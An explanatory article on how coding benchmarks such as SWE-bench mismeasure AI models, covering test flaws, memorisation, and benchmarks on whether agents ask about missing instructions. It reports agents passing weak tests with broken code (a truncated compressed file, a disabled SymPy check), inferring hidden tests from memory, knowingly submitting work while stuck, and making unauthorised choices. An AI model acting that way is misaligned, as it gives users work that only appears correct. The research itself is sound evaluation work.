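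OpenAI published the results in February 2026. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of one particular solution and rejecting other correct ones. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for behaviour the task description doesn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

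The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. The issue is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made this change wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing it, but its name does not appear in the issue. If a model gives the same function another name, or solves the problem without a new function, the import fails and the tests stop before checking the diagrams.

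The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task description covers. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p, and gives an example with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and one of its changes allowed p to be a number that isn't prime. The tests cover all three fixes, but the model receives a description of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the others.

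OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but the 59.4% rate can't be applied to them, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests. If the 82 faulty tasks had been unsolvable, no model could have scored above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

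### How researchers detect contamination

OpenAI also checked for contamination in the same audit. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each SWE-bench Verified task and told it to find out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised about the task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions.

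All three models could recall some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence about a login function that queried the database when there was no username, and it reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of an issue and the exact change to the code from little more than the task's ID.

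These examples show that the models had seen the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, or figures to support its statement that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. A model that recalls a fix might also have been able to work it out. The fix that Gemini recited, for example, replaces one character with two in each of two lines.

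Anthropic has tried to estimate how memorisation affected the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an online guide to the model's *System Card* (2026), explains that a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. Identical comments counted as strong evidence, while code that any competent programmer would write in the same way counted for little. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks, using stricter and looser definitions of "suspicious". *Section 6* of the same guide reports that the pass rates remained stable and Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models under every definition.

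This is good evidence that copying whole fixes doesn't account for the improvement between models. It is weaker evidence against the effect of small remembered details, because a patch that relies on them may look nothing like the gold patch. For example, OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and used this to infer what the hidden tests would check.

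Rewriting the questions is another way to test for memorisation, since a model that relies on remembered answers should do worse on new versions of equal difficulty. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on the new versions (85.1%) than on the originals (83.2%). Anthropic left out its results for MMMU-Pro because it had found many of the benchmark's textbook images in its training data and couldn't easily write equivalent questions. Equivalent versions of SWE-bench tasks would also be hard to write, because each task depends on the history of a large project.

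HumanEval had shown signs of the same problem earlier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

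### Scores above 84%

OpenAI's audit suggested a limit of about 84% for SWE-bench Verified, but scores soon passed it. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to Agentpedia, which cites their system card. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September.

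A model that scores 95% has solved 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, because only 418 tasks are outside the faulty group. A model that scores 97% has solved at least 67 of the faulty tasks.

Recall is one explanation, and there is direct evidence of it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the `edit_only` case shows how a model can fill in a missing requirement by remembering the project's history.

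Some of the solutions may instead be good guesses. In pylint-4551, the tests import `get_annotation` together with an existing function, `get_visibility`. A model that followed the project's naming habits could well choose the required name without having seen the fix. This is a useful skill, since a programmer who joined the project would also try to follow its naming habits, but it isn't the skill the issue describes.

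The audit may also have been too strict. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but reviewers who see an unstated requirement may underestimate how often a capable model will meet it anyway. This explanation overlaps with that of good guessing, because a task that models can solve by sensible guessing is not impossible.

The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes, though Anthropic's check makes it unlikely that wholesale copying explains most of the rise. One could test this by dividing the 82 tasks into those where the required name follows from the surrounding code and those where it is arbitrary. Guessing should work only on the first group, while recall should work on both. But as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI hasn't published which tasks its reviewers considered faulty, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Until someone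 does, it's safest to treat scores above 84% as a mix of real bug-fixing skill and an unknown amount of help from memory.

### Wrong code that passes

An audit of failed tasks can only reveal tests that are too strict. Other researchers checked whether code that had passed SWE-bench's tests was correct.

Some wrong code passed because SWE-bench graded each change using only the test files that the original developers had edited for that fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the project's tests on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed.

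Running every existing test still misses mistakes that no developer thought to test for. In one SymPy task, creating a point with ordinary coordinates under a certain setting caused an error message about imaginary numbers. An agent removed the message by switching off the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was active, but SymPy would then accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write tests that would expose differences between the agents' patches and the gold patches, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. These patches weren't necessarily wrong, but when the researchers examined 77 of them by hand, they were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. They estimate that the two weaknesses together had raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

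Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also generated extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose own tests were inadequate. For example, one issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of its two inputs, but the test only covered data missing from both. They also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes misread them, such as by treating a line of description as the name of a test. Correcting both problems changed the ranks of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries.

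In a more aggressive search, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write patches that were subtly wrong but passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Some of those rejections are debatable. One Django task is to change how a password is passed to a database program. The new test uses a numeric password, and 25 patches failed it because they didn't convert the number to text. The gold patch does convert it, but the issue doesn't mention numbers, so the new test arguably checks for the same kind of unstated requirement that OpenAI criticised.

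Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *TESTJACK*. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description, studies a passing solution and writes tests for anything the solution seems to miss. The gold patch must pass each new test, and a second agent rejects tests for behaviour that the description doesn't require. Under these rules, only 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing runs on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong, which lowers its score from 80.5% to 74.4%. The newer model, as well as the fairer tests, may explain the difference from the 19.8% in SWE-ABS.

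The newer benchmarks did worse. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, although its designers had written the tests by hand to avoid weak ones. One DeepSWE test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another. A model's code passed by cutting off the end of the file that had to be smaller, which made it impossible to decompress. The study counts a solution as wrong if it misses any requirement, and long tasks have many, so the 43.5% includes minor oversights as well as useless code. AI agents carried out the audit. A version of the method that saved work by reusing tests from one solution on others agreed with the full version on only about half of its rejections, mostly because the task descriptions were ambiguous.

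### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from projects in several programming languages. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

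OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of them by running tests and inspecting the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

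Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that were too strict and requirements that the description left out. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which is more than a quarter of the tasks they called broken. The 30% therefore includes tasks that models can wrongly pass as well as tasks they unfairly fail.

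Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models passed by copying the solution from the project's commit history, the record of all past changes to the code. A model can do this without having memorised the task, and removing the later history from the test environment prevents it. Switching to DeepSWE raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed.

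### Which way the flaws push scores

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | MMLU's virology questions | Usually lowers it |
| Tests insist on one solution | The function name in pylint-4551 | Lowers it |
| Tests cover unstated requirements | The two extra fixes in sympy-18199 | Lowers it |
| Tests miss mistakes | The disabled check in SymPy | Raises it |
| Answers in the training data | The recited gold patches | Raises it |
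| Answers in the test environment | Commit history in SWE-bench Pro | Raises it |

These effects do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose a model correctly fixes 400 of 500 issues, but strict tests reject 40 of its good fixes and weak tests accept 40 bad ones. Its score is still the correct 80%, but 80 of the 500 individual results are wrong. Another model may recall more answers or guess more unstated names, so the same flaws would change its score by a different amount.

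Flaws in a benchmark affect rankings most when scores are close. GPT-4 scored 88% on HumanEval and Codex scored 29%, so a few faulty problems couldn't change which ranked higher. In September 2026, the first and seventh models on SWE-bench Verified were only ten tasks apart, and OpenAI had found faults in 82 of the benchmark's tasks.

Most audits also looked for errors in only one direction. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on tasks that a model often failed, while the studies that added tests examined only code that had passed. Yao and colleagues' figure of 74.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes undeserved passes but doesn't add back any good fixes that strict tests had rejected, so the model's true success rate could be higher.

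Ganhotra proposes publishing every score with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the model's score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Companies already provide a little of this information, such as the footnotes about possible memorisation that accompany the coding scores in the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 announcements.

### What a flawless test would leave open

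Better auditing can make a score an accurate count of the tasks a model completed correctly, but it doesn't make those tasks more like the work someone wants done. Even with a perfect answer key, a virology exam can't show whether a model would ask a patient about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

Some repairs remove information about real use, as when vague bug reports were dropped from SWE-bench Verified. The obvious ways to make pylint-4551 fair are to add the function's name, `get_annotation`, to the issue or to drop the task. OpenAI notes that the issues and pull requests behind these benchmarks come from long discussions between developers. There, a maintainer who wanted that name would ask for it, and the programmer would change it in a minute. A fair test with a fixed answer has to include such requirements in advance, so it can't measure how well a model finds them out.

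## Experiments with incomplete or ambiguous instructions

Researchers test how models handle incomplete or ambiguous instructions by taking a task with a known solution, removing part of the description or making it vaguer, and comparing the results with those on the complete version. In most of these experiments, the agent can also question a simulated person who knows the missing details. The gaps are deliberate, unlike those that auditors found in SWE-bench, so the researchers know exactly what the agent has to find out.

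### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether agents know when to ask for help. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues started with 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns plain-English questions into database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

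Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received the task with all the missing information supplied at the start. In the second, it received the incomplete task and could not ask questions. In the third, it received the incomplete task and a tool called `ask_human`, which sent its questions to an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of a person. If a question addressed one of the planted gaps, Llama returned the stored answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions mentioned a knowledgeable colleague and told them to ask when they couldn't resolve something themselves.

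The percentages below are the tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, everything stated | Database, must decide what to ask | Coding, everything stated | Coding, must decide what to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

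The drops are so large partly because a single unresolved gap makes the whole task fail, so a model can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have four on average. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts (0.612⁴) and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%.

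Reading the task is not enough to find the gaps. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task and the question tool, it found 11% of the gaps. It found the rest by looking through the database, where it might discover, for instance, that seven columns contain school ratings and nothing indicates which one to use.

### Ask-F1

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but nobody would want to work with it. Elfeki and colleagues therefore score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent finds. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

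Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each reveal a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. Their ordinary average is 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for poor questions by asking more of them.

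The two components also show how a model fails. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had almost the same precision (55.3% and 54.3%). But GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per task, compared with 4.5 for Opus 4.6, and found only 14.0% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and found nearly as many gaps as Opus 4.6, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant.

Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer without asking a question. This happened in 8 of the 20 database runs with the question tool that a judge model flagged because the agent had pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly submitted bad work.

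### Limits of HiL-Bench

To make asking practically the only way to succeed, Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without the question tool. They also excluded gaps that an experienced programmer could fill without asking, by using a common default such as retrying a failed connection three times. These choices make HiL-Bench a good test of asking, but predicting success at a workplace also requires knowing how common each kind of gap is there, as the earlier example of clear and ambiguous tasks showed.

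The simulated human is also stricter than a real one. It fills at most one gap per question and rejects questions that are too broad, whereas a colleague might respond to a vague question by explaining what they want. It applies its own rules fairly accurately. On a sample that people had labelled, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

Training can raise these low scores. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. On 30 new database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its success rate from 11% to 24%. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on coding tasks, which suggests that it learned more than which database details tend to be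 missing.

### From blurred bug reports to customer projects

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to replace each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a short summary that left out the important details. They then tested six models with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary and a simulated user who had the full issue. When the instructions required the models to ask questions, all six did better than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

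It was harder to get the models to ask questions when they weren't required to. In a separate test, each model received either a full issue or a summary, and the prompt invited questions if something was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. With a prompt that stressed the importance of asking, this fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. Llama asked in nearly every case under the more insistent prompts, whether or not information was missing. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that recognising when to ask is a separate skill from using the answer.

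The summaries were often vaguer than real bug reports, which tend to include error messages or pieces of code even when they are incomplete. But the original issues are public, so a model might fill a gap from memory. On one summary about dates with two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder correctly assumed a rule from its knowledge of internet standards and received full credit on the tests.

Three studies from October 2026 used newer models and different kinds of work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four scaffolds, three times per version, or 20,160 runs in total. Agents that asked for clarification received no reply, so the study mainly measures how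 they proceed with the instructions they were given. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. With incomplete ones, the average success rate ranged from 33.7% to zero, depending on what was missing.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger projects based on 100 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent first questions a simulated client, with no set limit, then builds the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra had the best result of nine models, passing all the acceptance tests on 67% of the projects. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of the projects when given every requirement, 49% when it had to ask for the requirements, and 6% without any answers. Because it failed a quarter of the projects even with every requirement stated, missing information does not explain all its failures.

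The 49 customer projects in *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) were the hardest, and each had taken engineers more than a month. The benchmark gave the engineers' accepted solution a score of 1 and any solution that broke a firm requirement a score of 0. In one project, each stack in a warehouse must hold only one "product type". The request omits the fact that different batches of the same product count as different types, so an agent that sorts by product alone breaks the rule. The best of 18 combinations of model and scaffold averaged 0.551, and none matched the engineers in more than 6.12% of runs.

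These benchmarks differ too much for their scores to be ranked against each other, but three of them make the same comparison.

| Benchmark and system | No answers | Agent can ask | Everything stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero by design | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| FDE-Bench (20 of the projects), GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

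In every row, asking helps a lot but doesn't make up for all the missing information. SWE-Clar and FDE-Bench instruct the agent to clarify the requirements before starting, so their results are little evidence of whether it would have asked on its own.

Asking a good question doesn't guarantee a good result. In one FDE-Bench run, GPT-6 Astra asked whether a shop had to use stock from its own city before buying from a supplier. It then submitted a plan to buy an item from a supplier even though the local warehouse had 327 units. Its own check of the plan found no problem, but the run scored zero.

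### Which gaps do the most damage

AM-Bench offers the clearest comparison because it removes different kinds of information from the same tasks. It checks separately whether a run finishes the task and whether it obeys the rules, and a run succeeds only if it does both.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
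| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was unclear, which a user would soon notice. When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished as often as with complete instructions but broke those rules in 95% of runs, and a user who looked only at the finished work would not see the violations.

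Huang and colleagues held agents to the original rules even when the instructions no longer included them, so the zero in the last row doesn't show that the agents were careless in every run. A human who had never heard of a rule might break it too. Some rules are easier to guess than others. One prohibits access to secret material, which a careful agent might avoid without being told. The result does show how much agents depend on being told the rules.

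Agents also seldom asked about rules. To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing.

For bug reports, concrete evidence of the failure may matter most. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different combinations of details from SWE-bench issues and tested one open model on 700 of the altered issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar information had the strongest association with success, followed by guidance on how to make the fix, although the margins of error overlapped. They also found that additional questions often stopped helping, partly because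 users couldn't answer them. A small model that they trained to ask useful, answerable questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Agents seem to be better at working out what a user broadly wants than at finding technical details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with lists of what they needed to establish before coding. The agents covered the purpose and scope of a request most reliably. Codex covered only 42% of the points on how the code was organised and a similar share of those on what the data meant.

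### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have replaced those in the original HiL-Bench study and score much higher. In late 2026, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 scored only 24% across both kinds of task in the April study, so the set-up has probably changed, and only scores within the current list are comparable.

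Newer models have not always scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 39.7%. Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and the original study showed that models can learn to ask the questions the benchmark rewards.

Still, the same pattern appears in FDE-Bench, where GPT-6 Astra's questions covered about 84% of the hidden requirements and those of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro covered about 46%. The April figures are not evidence that today's models can't ask for help.

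Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 99.4% on SWE-bench Pro V2, where the instructions are complete, but 57.0% on HiL-Bench, where some information is missing. The two tests use different scaffolds and only partly similar tasks, so the missing information doesn't explain all of the 42-point difference. Still, a model can score near 100% with complete instructions without handling incomplete ones well.

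### Why complete instructions hide the difference

An agent that asks about missing information and an equally able one that always guesses get the same score when the task description contains everything they need. HiL-Bench found a similar pattern. With complete information, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both solved 86.0% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-Codex.

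Incomplete instructions can also change how models rank. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on complete instructions, but the two lowest averages on incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last on complete instructions and first when the goal was missing.

Scores on complete tasks are still useful, because incomplete tasks also require the ability they measure. A model that can't write the program will fail even if it asks good questions. In FDE-Bench, the three best systems with complete information were also the three best, in the same order, when they had to ask for information. But ordinary benchmarks can't measure the additional skill of noticing what is missing.

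Making the instructions incomplete does not always reveal that skill, because the tests must also detect a wrong guess. In a small experiment, coding agents worked on a program in which a returns queue and a warehouse queue shared a function for setting priorities. The task was to add an "expedite" priority, but nothing indicated whether it should apply only to returns or to both queues. The agents had a tool for asking questions and were told to use it if an ambiguity prevented them from justifying a solution.

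In five of nine runs, the agent asked for clarification and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice for both queues. All four versions passed every test, although the program's owner could hardly have wanted both behaviours. The tests checked that existing features still worked, but they couldn't properly check the new one, because a test requiring either behaviour would have settled the question the task left open. Nine runs on one artificial task can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an agent's code can pass every test even when the agent has made a decision it wasn't authorised to make.

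### When a guess is better than a question

Agents should often guess rather than ask. A programmer who asks about every variable name wastes more time than an occasional wrong name would. If the change is small and someone will review it, a sensible first version may be the quickest way to find out what the user wants, because people often find it easier to correct an example than to answer an abstract question.

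The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. Guessing costs p × L on average. If the answer would settle the matter, asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose a user needs five minutes to answer an agent's question. An agent choosing a file name might have a 30% chance of picking one the user dislikes, but renaming the file takes a minute. Guessing would lose 0.3 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. An agent about to delete old records might be 98% sure that nobody needs them, but restoring them would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Guessing would lose 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes on average, so the agent should ask, even though it is much surer of the answer than it was about the file name.

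In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the burden on the user. The tasks included a guessing game, medical diagnosis and flight booking. These agents did at least as well as agents that asked whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, even when the researchers had tuned that level by hand for each task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also found that an assistant that asked only when the expected benefit exceeded the burden of asking completed more tasks and asked fewer questions than the alternatives.

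HiL-Bench can't assess this trade-off because it excludes gaps that a sensible guess would fill. Ask-F1 also treats every question as equally burdensome and every gap as equally important. In FDE-Bench, systems that covered more of the hidden requirements produced better solutions, but those with higher precision did not. Precision varied little between systems, so any effect would be hard to detect. But on a project that takes a month, finding one more requirement is probably worth a few unnecessary questions.

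The calculation also assumes that the agent knows it has a decision to make. An agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists will set p close to zero and go ahead, however large L is. This fits the AM-Bench runs in which agents finished the work, broke a rule nobody had told them about and rarely asked. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state which actions and data are allowed before describing the result they want.

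## Experiments in which people use the models

In most of the experiments with incomplete instructions, a simulated person answered the agent's questions. Other experiments involve real people. In one design, researchers have a model do some tasks alone, then have people do the same tasks with its help. The comparison shows how well the model's ability carries over when people have to use it through conversation. Another design compares people who use a model with people who don't, which shows whether the model helps them.

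### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into conversations between people and a chatbot. The questions cover conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics, and exclude those with known errors. The researchers paid 650 people to answer three questions each on their own and nine more with a chatbot, with a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, chosen at random. People could ask it anything but couldn't paste in the question, because the study was meant to imitate someone with a question in mind.

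Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, in two ways. In the usual MMLU format, it had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it received the question and the options and could answer at any length.

| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
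| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths, Llama | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths, Llama | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics, Llama | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

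The last column shows results for people who could use the chatbot straight away. Half the participants instead had to try each question themselves first, and their results were similar.

In mathematics and physics, people using GPT-4o did much better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in mathematics. On moral scenarios, where people already did well without help, people using Llama did far better than Llama alone.

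The letter-only score predicted these results poorly, with an average error of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for the free-text score. So part of the gap between an MMLU score and real use is due to the answer format, not to users. A model that must answer a high school maths problem with one letter cannot write out its working, so its score can be too low as well as too high.

The difference between the models also shrank. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when both worked alone in free text, but by only 9 when people used them, and by 5 when people tried the question first. GPT-4o still led in all five subjects among people who used the chatbot straight away. Someone choosing between the two by their scores would have picked the better model but overestimated its advantage. Because the two models differ so much in ability, this result doesn't show whether scores would correctly rank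 models that are closer. In a pilot with 100 people, the researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and dropped the smaller model from the main study.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Only 34% of the ChatBench conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. (GPT-4o did the labelling, so the figure is approximate.)

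Chang and colleagues studied how errors arose by looking at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that a user working with it got wrong. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer and the user submitted a different one. In another 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

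The ban on pasting probably made this worse. The free-text score may be a better prediction for people who can paste in an error message or a homework sheet.

When people answered alone and then used the chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Users also sometimes rejected a model's mistakes, a check that is missing when an agent works unattended. They did so especially with Llama, which made more mistakes.

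### Medical advice for the public

In medicine, the loss was much larger. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a health problem and asked what they would do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

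Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering), or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

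Given the full scenario without a human user, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was just as good at choosing the level of care and better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

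The transcripts show two points at which information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

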